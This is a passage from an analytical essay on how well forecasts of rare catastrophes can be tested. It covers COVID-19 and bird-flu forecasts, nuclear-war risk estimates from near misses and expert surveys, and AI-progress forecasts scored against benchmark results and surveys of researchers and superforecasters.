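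McAndrew and Reich also tried a remedy for forecasts that change their own outcome. In early May 2020 they asked for two forecasts of daily cases in Texas in mid-June. The pooled forecast was 1,358 if the state continued to loosen its restrictions and 825 if it did not. Texas reopened its shops, and cases reached nearly 1,800, so the first forecast was 23% too low. The second can never be checked, like the engineer's second forecast for the dam. It can also be unclear which condition came true. For example, Washington State reopened 25 of its 39 counties, and the researchers counted that as not taking the faster route.

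### The dispute over point forecasts

Some critics concluded from this record that the forecasts were bad, and others that nobody should have made them. The *International Journal of Forecasting* invited both sides to debate.

John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist, warned in March 2020 that governments were making enormous decisions without reliable data. In June, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that forecasting had largely failed despite excellent modellers and sophisticated tools. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and selective reporting, among other things. They thought policymakers needed forecasts but got ones that were unreliable and too pessimistic.

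In April, Ioannidis had estimated that the United States would have fewer than 40,000 COVID-19 deaths that season. The statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020) that Ioannidis's article on failed forecasts did not mention this estimate.

Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, thought that "both forecasters and their critics are wrong". They objected to giving a single number for the size of a pandemic, even one that turned out to be right. Part of their argument is that a small error in the growth rate produces a large error in the forecast. If 100 people are infected and cases double every four days, there will be about 3.3 million cases after 60 days. If cases double every three days, there will be about 105 million, or 32 times as many.

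On Marani and colleagues' curve, pandemics ten times as intense are one-fifth as frequent, so they contribute about twice as much to the average intensity. Each further tenfold increase in intensity doubles the contribution again, so the sum grows without limit and the average is infinite on paper. The world's population sets a limit, but the average then depends almost entirely on the largest pandemics possible, which nobody has seen. Averaging past death tolls doesn't help either. Taleb and colleagues calculate that for one heavy-tailed distribution, milder than that of pandemics, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 observations do for a bell curve.

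Taleb and colleagues relied on *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which studied 72 epidemics from the past 2,500 years and found a tail heavy enough to make the average infinite. Ioannidis and colleagues objected that this sample consisted of history's worst outbreaks and left out millions of tiny ones. Taleb and colleagues replied that they were studying the extremes on purpose, and that the result held in random subsets of 30 epidemics. That answers the objection about selection fairly well. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) raised a harder objection. It reanalysed the data and found that distributions with thinner tails might fit equally well. It is difficult to tell which distribution is right from 72 data points, hardly any of them near the top of the range.

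Taleb and colleagues are right to criticize point forecasts of deaths, and Gelman agreed that such forecasts are "close to useless". But many forecasters, including McAndrew and Reich's experts, gave ranges, which are still possible when the distribution of deaths has a heavy tail. Even if the average is infinite, the median and the probability that deaths will exceed 10 million are defined.

Taleb and colleagues accept that such threshold probabilities can be forecast but consider them "essentially useless for risk management", because they do not show how far losses might exceed the threshold. This is a serious problem for an insurer who has promised to cover every death above 10 million. It matters less if the forecaster also gives probabilities for 100 million and a billion deaths, as the Oxford survey did in part, and it does not arise for extinction, since nothing lies beyond that threshold.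 The difficulty with a probability of extinction is estimating it accurately, which Taleb and colleagues' argument about averages does not address.

### Bird flu

Forecasters had another chance to estimate pandemic risk when H5N1, a bird flu virus, turned up in American dairy cattle in the spring of 2024. By early 2025, about 70 people in the United States had caught it and one had died. In *H5N1: Much More Than You Wanted To Know* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that it would start a human pandemic within a year at about 5%. That estimate was fairly bold because it implied that H5N1 alone roughly doubled the usual risk. The five influenza pandemics since 1918 amount to a base rate of a little under 5% a year for all strains together.

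The year passed without an H5N1 pandemic, which favours an estimate of 1% over Alexander's 5% by a factor of only 1.04.

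## Near misses as evidence, tested on nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so analysts can't count nuclear wars as they count epidemics. Instead, some of them count near misses, events that would have ended in disaster if something else had also gone wrong. The calculation has the same form as the one that Wheatley and colleagues made from reactor precursors:

yearly rate of nuclear war = crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war

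The second factor, unlike a pump's failure rate, depends on how leaders and officers would behave in a situation that has hardly ever arisen.

### One crisis and an unknown factor

In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), Hellman, a Stanford engineer, considers only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. He treats his estimate as a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause. He divides the path to war into four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war.

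*Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) reports his figures for the first three steps. He found three events that could have started a crisis: the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and a plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in about 50 years is 6% a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, which gives 33%. Hellman put the chance that a major crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, so the yearly chance of nuclear use is between

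0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.2% and 0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 ≈ 1%

The first two factors contain less information than they seem to. Multiplied together, they give one crisis in 50 years, and a longer list of possible triggers would have left that product unchanged by raising the first factor and lowering the second in proportion. A single crisis in 50 years is consistent with any underlying rate from about one every 9 years to one every 2,000 years.

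The record says even less about the third factor. The world has been through one crisis of this kind and survived it, which would happen half the time if the chance of escalation were 50% and almost always if it were 0.1%. Holding the rate of crises at one in 50 years, the result depends entirely on this factor:

| Chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use | Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance in a century |
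|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 2% |
| 10% | 1 in 500 | 18% |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 63% |

Full-scale war requires one more step, which nobody has observed either. If that step also has a 10% to 50% chance of happening, the yearly risk of full-scale war is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 200.

Estimates of war by mistake have the same problem. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, looked for periods of high alert, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. For American strategic forces, the main one they found was again the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

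Experts disagree enormously about the chance of escalation. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises set in 2029 that had each already killed 25 people. They estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one level of violence to the next, up to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, one participant's answers implied about a 9% chance of such an attack, while another's implied about one in a billion trillion.

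Part of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. A 10% chance at each of five steps gives 1 in 100,000, while a 1% chance at each gives 1 in 10 billion. But participants also disagreed about how a crisis would escalate. In one North Korean crisis, a participant was almost certain that any attack on an American state would follow directly from the opening clash, while another was certain that the two sides would go through every step in turn. The estimates varied so much that the researchers could not tell whether a crisis with North Korea was more dangerous than one with China or Russia.

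### Narrow escapes or working safeguards

People who agree on the list of near misses can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Hellman thinks the world has been lucky, and estimates that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in 66 years of nuclear deterrence, though it was only 0.13% of the time. According to a report from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a system as complex as nuclear deterrence can fail as a whole even when no single part has obviously failed. If so, the good record of each safeguard is weak evidence that the whole system is safe.

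On the other reading, the same incidents show that safeguards work, because something stopped each one from escalating. A false alarm that officers correctly dismiss is a successful test of the warning system and its staff. Rowan's *A Perfect Record* describes this tension for accidents with nuclear weapons, where the safety record is impressive but may not last.

People's views of the past are closely related to their forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers that 34 forecasters gave in 1997. Those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile tended to see more close calls in the Cold War (a correlation of 0.79) and to give higher probabilities of nuclear war in the following century (0.77).

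Even a much worse accident might not settle the argument. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked specialists and skilled forecasters how their forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe would change if a nuclear weapon went off by accident before 2030. The median respondent in each group would not have changed their forecast, and about 15% would have lowered it, because the accident might frighten governments into acting.

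To separate the two readings, historians would need to know how many safeguards remained when each incident stopped, and whether those safeguards would have failed together. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he doubted that the Americans would start a war with so few missiles and did not trust the new satellite system. The system had apparently mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The incident fits the definition of inadvertent war in Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, in which a country mistakes something like a malfunction or the weather for an attack.

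Suppose a different officer would have had an even chance of reporting the alarm as a real attack. Two safeguards would have remained: commanders could have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing, and Soviet leaders could have refused to launch. If each safeguard had a 1 in 10 chance of failing, independently of the other, the chance of war was 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5%. If everyone in the chain already expected an American attack, each safeguard might have had an even chance of failing, and the chance of war was 12.5%. Petrov's decision is equally consistent with both figures.

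Other evidence could distinguish strong safeguards from narrow escapes. Soviet records might show whether a launch order required confirmation by radar, and how other officers responded to simulated alarms. A full count of false alarms would also help. If the safeguards were strong and independent, nearly all alarms should have stopped at the first check. If many reached the last check, the escapes were narrow. A list of famous incidents can't show this, because it leaves out the alarms that somebody dismissed in the first minute.

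### Estimates from 1962 to 2024

President John F. Kennedy later put the odds that the Soviet Union would go to war over Cuba in 1962 at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. This estimate is a recollection and refers to war, not specifically nuclear war. Kennedy's advisers did not all share his sense of danger. The history that the Carnegie Endowment quotes describes "hawks" who favoured the option most likely to remove the missiles, even at a small risk of disaster, and "doves" who wanted above all to minimise that risk.

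The 1997 forecasters estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, not merely as a warning shot. Experts on the spread of nuclear weapons gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25. The other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. The forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so nobody could choose 1% or 2%.

*The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported much higher figures. Richard Lugar, an American senator, polled 85 experts on nuclear proliferation and national security in late 2004 and early 2005, asking for the chance of an attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. The median answer was 10% for the next five years and 20% for the next ten, and the averages were 16.4% and 29.2%. Most respondents thought terrorists were a more likely source of such an attack than a government.

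Lugar warned that his survey was not a scientific poll. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found 119 documents that cited it, only 14 of which openly criticised its methods or results. They also noticed that many answers clustered around 50%. On the ten-year question, 13 of the 79 answers fell between 50% and 59%, with only one in the band below and one in the band above. Some of those respondents may have written 50% to mean that they had no idea.

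In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion within a year at 20% (Arms Control Wonk, 2007). The site's author thought the true figure was about a tenth of that, and pointed out that a 20% annual chance compounds to nearly 90% over ten years.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 prompted many new estimates of nuclear risk over short periods. In March, eight members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated a Londoner's chance of being killed by a Russian nuclear weapon in the following month. All eight had excellent track records, but their answers ranged from 5 in 100 billion to 2 in 10,000. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on nuclear risk in 2022, gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning that year and about a 7% chance of a Russian nuclear test. According to the report, escalation was most likely to come from an accident or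 a false alarm.

In that autumn's best-known estimate, reported by the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Such estimates influenced policy. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% in the chance of Russian nuclear use was extremely serious, and that this concern partly explained American reluctance to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

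*Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, October 2022) compared the risk of nuclear war to playing Russian roulette once a year, up from once every 15 years before Russia invaded Ukraine. With one bullet in six chambers, that is an increase from a little over 1% a year to about 17%.

The largest survey of nuclear experts is the 2024 study by Williams and colleagues, a joint project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It asked for the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate.

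| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

People who gave high estimates pointed to tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of weapons and the decline of arms control. Those who gave low estimates cited the lack of nuclear attacks since 1945, deterrence through the threat of mutual destruction, and better safety mechanisms. Some added that killing 10 million people would take a large exchange aimed at major cities.

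The superforecasters' 1% seems inconsistent with an earlier result that Williams and colleagues also report. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a different group of superforecasters gave a median probability of 1.8% that nuclear weapons would reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050. That is about 0.06% a year for some 800 million deaths, while the 2024 figure is about 0.05% a year for 10 million. The smaller disaster should be more likely, probably by a wide margin. The groups answered at different times, the first soon after the invasion of Ukraine, but the comparison still suggests that the size of the disaster influenced the answers less than it should have.

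### What the outcomes can test

For each of these forecasts whose period has ended, the event did not happen. The table compares four of them with a rival forecast of 1% for the same event, and shows how strongly the outcome favours the rival.

| Forecast | Stated chance | Factor in favour of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, war over Cuba | 33% to 50% | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Experts in 1997, nuclear use within 25 years | 11% | 1.1 |
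| Lugar survey, nuclear attack within 10 years | 29.2% | 1.4 |
| Garwin, nuclear explosion within a year | 20% | 1.2 |

A quiet year favors a forecast of 1% over one of 10% by a factor of only 1.1. Most of the forecasts for 2022 are too low for a quiet year to count against them. Hellman's roulette is easier to test because its risk recurs every year, but even at 17% a year there was a 58% chance of getting through the next three years of war. Nobody can score the intelligence agencies' 50% estimate, because the Russians withdrew from Kherson in November 2022 before Ukrainian forces could encircle them.

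Scores can also mislead, because when no war occurs, the lowest forecast always scores best. The proliferation experts of 1997 scored better on nuclear war than the other forecasters, as did people who thought the Cold War had fewer close calls. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

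The Lugar survey is a partial exception, since its figures were high and it asked about several kinds of attack. Booker and colleagues report that none of the attacks had happened by the time they wrote. On the nuclear question alone, this refutes only the four respondents who answered 100%, because the average answer implied a 71% chance of a decade without a nuclear attack. As an illustration, Booker and colleagues treated the answers as a distribution of possible values for the true risk, then updated that distribution on the outcome. The average ten-year risk fell from 29.2% to 23.2%. If the true risk stayed the same, a second decade without a nuclear attack would lower the average only to about 19%.

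The other questions make the case against the respondents stronger. For the same ten years, their average answers were 32.6% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 30.5% for a chemical one and 39.8% for a radioactive "dirty bomb" affecting a large part of a city. If the four risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be

0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.602 ≈ 20%

Lugar recognised that the risks were not independent and put the combined risk at up to 70%, which leaves a 30% chance of no attack. A sceptic who had put it at 10% would have given a 90% chance of no attack, so the outcome favours the sceptic's estimate by a factor of three. The respondents also expected too many new nuclear powers. Their median forecast was four within ten years, but the only plausible candidate is North Korea, which first tested a bomb in 2006.

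The respondents therefore probably exaggerated the dangers in general, as critics suspected at the time. Some noted that people who worry about security threats are the most likely to become experts on them. But Booker and colleagues go too far if they mean that the respondents predicted poorly on the nuclear question alone. Lugar also published the survey to win support for securing weapons and nuclear material, and any success he had would have made the forecasts look less accurate.

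Forecasts of events that could lead to nuclear war are easier to score than forecasts of the war itself, because some of those events do happen. Between 1988 and 2022, India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out tests that made them declared nuclear powers. The proliferation experts predicted such changes better than the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Williams and colleagues included similar questions that will resolve by 2030. Their median expert gave a 20% chance of a conflict between India and Pakistan that kills more than 500 people in a calendar year, and their median superforecaster gave 6.5%. The outcomes will help show which group better judges the rate of crises, the first factor, but a conflict that stays conventional will provide little evidence about the chance of escalation.

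## Forecasts of technology milestones, tested on AI progress

A technology milestone is the first time a machine or method does something, so it has no past cases. Nuclear weapons, for example, were once unprecedented, and physicists disagreed about whether anyone could build them. Unlike with extinction, people are still alive afterwards to score the forecasts, so milestones can test forecasters' judgement where past frequencies give little help.

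On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason to say so, because the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. Experimenters fired protons at nuclei, but most missed because protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other.

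Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in the newspaper and soon thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of neutrons would double at every step. After 80 steps it would pass 10²⁴, about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first chain reaction in Chicago four years later.

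According to Szilard, Fermi still considered a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939. When a colleague, Isidor Rabi, asked what that meant, Fermi said about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. The chain reaction that followed does not show that Fermi's 10% was wrong. People also retell such stories mainly when the milestone is reached, so a fairer test needs a complete list of forecasts.

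### Military technology in 2020

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, the US Army scientists Kott and Perconti (2018) compiled 81 statements about the technology of ground warfare in 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed, on a scale from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement earned full marks if anyone in the world had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale, or put one into use, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76.

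That is far better than the result of an earlier review by Fye and colleagues, cited by Kott and Perconti, which found that only 14% of forecasts looking 11 years or more ahead had succeeded. Much of the gap is probably due to scoring. Fye's team allowed an error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 succeeded only if the event came between 2004 and 2016. The Army study accepted any date up to 2020, so a technology that arrived 15 years early still counted as a success. Together, the results suggest that people can often predict which technologies are coming but are much less often right about when they will arrive.

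The Army study also can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. Many of the original forecasts came with conditions, such as "if research makes enough progress", and Kott and Perconti rewrote these as plain statements that the technology would exist. The study also left out technologies that arrived but that none of the forecasters had predicted, and Kott and Perconti consider such a miss just as serious as a false prediction.

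Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. A review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found that about 80% were correct in computing and communications, but fewer than half were correct in other fields. Its author suggested that computers had been getting steadily better and cheaper, so forecasters could extend the trend. AI should be one of the easier technologies to forecast, based on that record.

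### The MATH benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each question. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of them.

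The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was a score of 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that this result was in the far upper tail of their combined distribution. They had not expected scores above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that forecast too bold. He had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety for a separate forecast for 2026. The 2022 result fell at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, which means the group had given only about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than 50.3%.

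Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which explains part of the miss. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought it 90% likely that even without this limit, 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. Google also published its result on the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too high. The exact day of a sudden jump is hard to predict, but a good forecast would have given more probability to a jump within the year.

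The score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was also far above the forecast, at about 68% against 57.1%, and the score on a video-understanding test was somewhat above its forecast. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on only one benchmark, a robustness test that measures how well a system recognises images altered to fool it.

Some forecasters adjusted quickly. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. Metaculus users did slightly better than he did, while the MMLU result again fell far outside the range given by Hypermind's forecasters. Two good forecasts are little evidence of skill, but they show that the next year's results could still be predicted after the first year's surprise.

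### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys by the research group AI Impacts cover longer periods. In 2016, the group surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. It put nearly identical questions to such researchers in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the latter of which had 2,778 respondents. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Analysts then fitted a curve to each person's answers and combined the curves. Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024) that both steps involve judgement.

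The main milestone is the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, and ChatGPT appeared between the two. Some of the 13-year shift may reflect who answered, because the 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two.

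The researchers can't have held these dates very firmly. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for automating every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. The two dates should be close, because machines that can do every task can do every job.

Some of the narrower milestones forecast in 2016 can now be checked, and the forecasts erred in both directions. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, and none did. They expected AI to write a good school essay by 2026, but chatbots could do so by 2023. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in about 2050, and it did so about 25 years early.

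The 2016 forecast for when AI would produce theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal was around 2060. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence still predicted that AI would not get a paper into such a journal that year. The blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a large number of new theorems that summer that seemed to refute the prediction, although it turned out to be less clear whether the prediction had failed.

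### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven mathematical problems. By 2025 only one had been solved, by a human. That year the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI forecasts, asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 20% by the end of 2030. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 60% by 2040.

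On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, with a computer-checked proof. An internal AI system had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down, producing infinite speeds. A week earlier, OpenAI had set the system to work on all six open problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

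The LEAP question resolves "Yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that someone has found a solution. Three days after OpenAI's announcement, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as having "apparently been settled" and the evaluation process as "deliberately unhurried". If the institute says nothing firmer by the first deadline, at the end of 2027, the question could formally resolve "No" for that date even though the proof exists. The 2030 deadline leaves much more time.

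Some mathematicians also objected that OpenAI had solved the wrong problem. Its proof uses a carefully designed outside force to make the fluid break down, and most specialists wanted to know whether this can happen without one. Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the official problem statement allows such a force, so the proof settles the prize problem, which is what LEAP asked about.

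The terms matter even more for a stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

On its own, the solution is only mild evidence against the LEAP experts' forecast. Someone who had given a 50% chance of a solution by 2030 would have assigned it 2.5 times the probability they did. The researchers in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 did much worse. Their median date for solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

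### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored by group

That median comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares several groups' forecasts with what happened over about 18 months. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in LEAP, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

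| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026. Median LEAP expert: 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
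| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd suggests two reasons for his own misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he misread percentages. AI scores tend to follow a trend in which a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to a later rise from 10% to 20%, not to one from 10% to 12%.

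Todd's comparison has a weakness because he wrote in October 2026, when a forecast for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the two companies and their rivals by the end of 2026 may prove too high. The measures also tend to rise together, so a single burst of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once. Still, some of the gaps are far too large for the early scoring date to explain, and forecasts on other LEAP questions were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model matched that figure soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader noted that the score amounted to five problems out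 of 15.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on most benchmarks, though too low on one that tests hacking skills. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, and recent information helped. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes forecasts of FrontierMath scores made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The median earlier forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date by the end of 2024, when o3 scored 24%. The later forecasts were much higher.

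### Forecasts that came too early

AI also has a long history of forecasts whose dates were too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess forecast took 39 years to come true.

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case. In 2016 the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020. Neither prediction came true. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030. One superforecaster thought even 7% by 2027 was too high. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI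 Progress Forecasts*, he compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly. The discharge is slow because companies have to expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

His comparison separates forecasts of capability, which concern what a machine can do in a test or trial, from forecasts of social effect, which concern how widely people use it and what changes as a result. A car that drives itself safely around one city demonstrates a capability, but for such cars to provide most rides, companies also need permits, insurance, large fleets and willing passengers.

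In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hinton has since admitted that he was wrong about radiologists' jobs, as Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*. AI made radiologists more productive but did not replace them, because reading scans is only part of their work and hospitals had plenty more scans to read.

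Forecasters who expected AI to have little social effect have mostly been right so far. Todd and most others correctly predicted that it would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now. But the pattern of capabilities arriving early and social effects arriving late has exceptions. The capability to fold laundry did not arrive by the date forecast for robots, and AI companies' revenue, which depends on adoption, grew faster than superforecasters expected.

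### From faster progress to higher risk

If forecasters have underestimated AI's progress, should they also raise their estimates of catastrophe? The chance of a catastrophe by some date has two factors:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI capable of causing one by that date) × P(catastrophe by that date, given such AI)

The milestone record mostly bears on the chance that AI capable of causing a catastrophe will exist by a given date. Suppose someone puts that chance at 40% for 2040, and gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe by then if such AI exists. Their estimate of the total risk is 2%. If they raise the first figure to 80% because of rapid progress, the estimate doubles to 4%. The change is smaller for later dates, since someone who already gave a 90% chance of such AI by 2100 can raise their risk estimate by at most a ninth this way. Informed people's estimates of the total risk can differ by a factor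 of a hundred or more, and errors about the speed of progress explain little of that difference.

The two factors are clearly separate in the history of nuclear weapons. Someone who knew for certain in 1933 that a bomb would exist by 1945 would have been right about the technology when Rutherford was wrong, but would not have known whether the yearly chance of nuclear war was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 5,000. Analysts still can't tell which is closer after some 80 years with the bomb.

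The second factor may also depend on speed. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities often arrive sooner than experts expect, and that safety measures then lag behind. Steinhardt's contest offers a little support, since skill at mathematics far exceeded the forecasts while robustness to tampering fell somewhat short. That is a single benchmark over a single year, and faster AI could also speed up safety research. But if developers plan safeguards around expert forecasts that are years too late, the safeguards may not be ready in time.

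How much speed matters also depends on how the catastrophe would happen. If AI could do enough harm only after governments and companies had given it control of armies, power grids or large parts of the economy, the slow spread of self-driving cars is a relevant precedent, and people would have some time to react. The surprises in mathematics would be more relevant if a few people with a capable model could build a weapon that kills millions, because that would not require widespread adoption. A forecaster correcting for past errors therefore has to decide which kind of disaster the estimate covers before choosing how much to adjust it.

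## Whether skill on short-term questions carries over to extinction risk

People often cite superforecasters as better judges of extinction risk than AI experts because of their record on other questions, even though superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. The argument is that some people forecast short-term events well and that their skill is general enough to work for distant and very rare events too, so their estimates of extinction risk deserve more weight than other people's. Accepting this argument usually leads to a much lower estimate of the risk from AI. In one large tournament in 2022, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

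### From one year to twenty-five

There is good evidence that some people are skilled at short-term forecasting. For the IARPA tournaments that began in 2011, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers picked out the best 2% of their volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them to work in teams. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the project won easily, even against intelligence analysts. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. The same people stayed ahead, which luck alone would not explain, although some people who score well are merely lucky.

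There is much less evidence that the skill carries over to other kinds of questions. IARPA's questions were precise, mostly resolved within about a year, and left out very unlikely events. Older long-range forecasts can't supply the missing evidence because many are too vague to score, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out.

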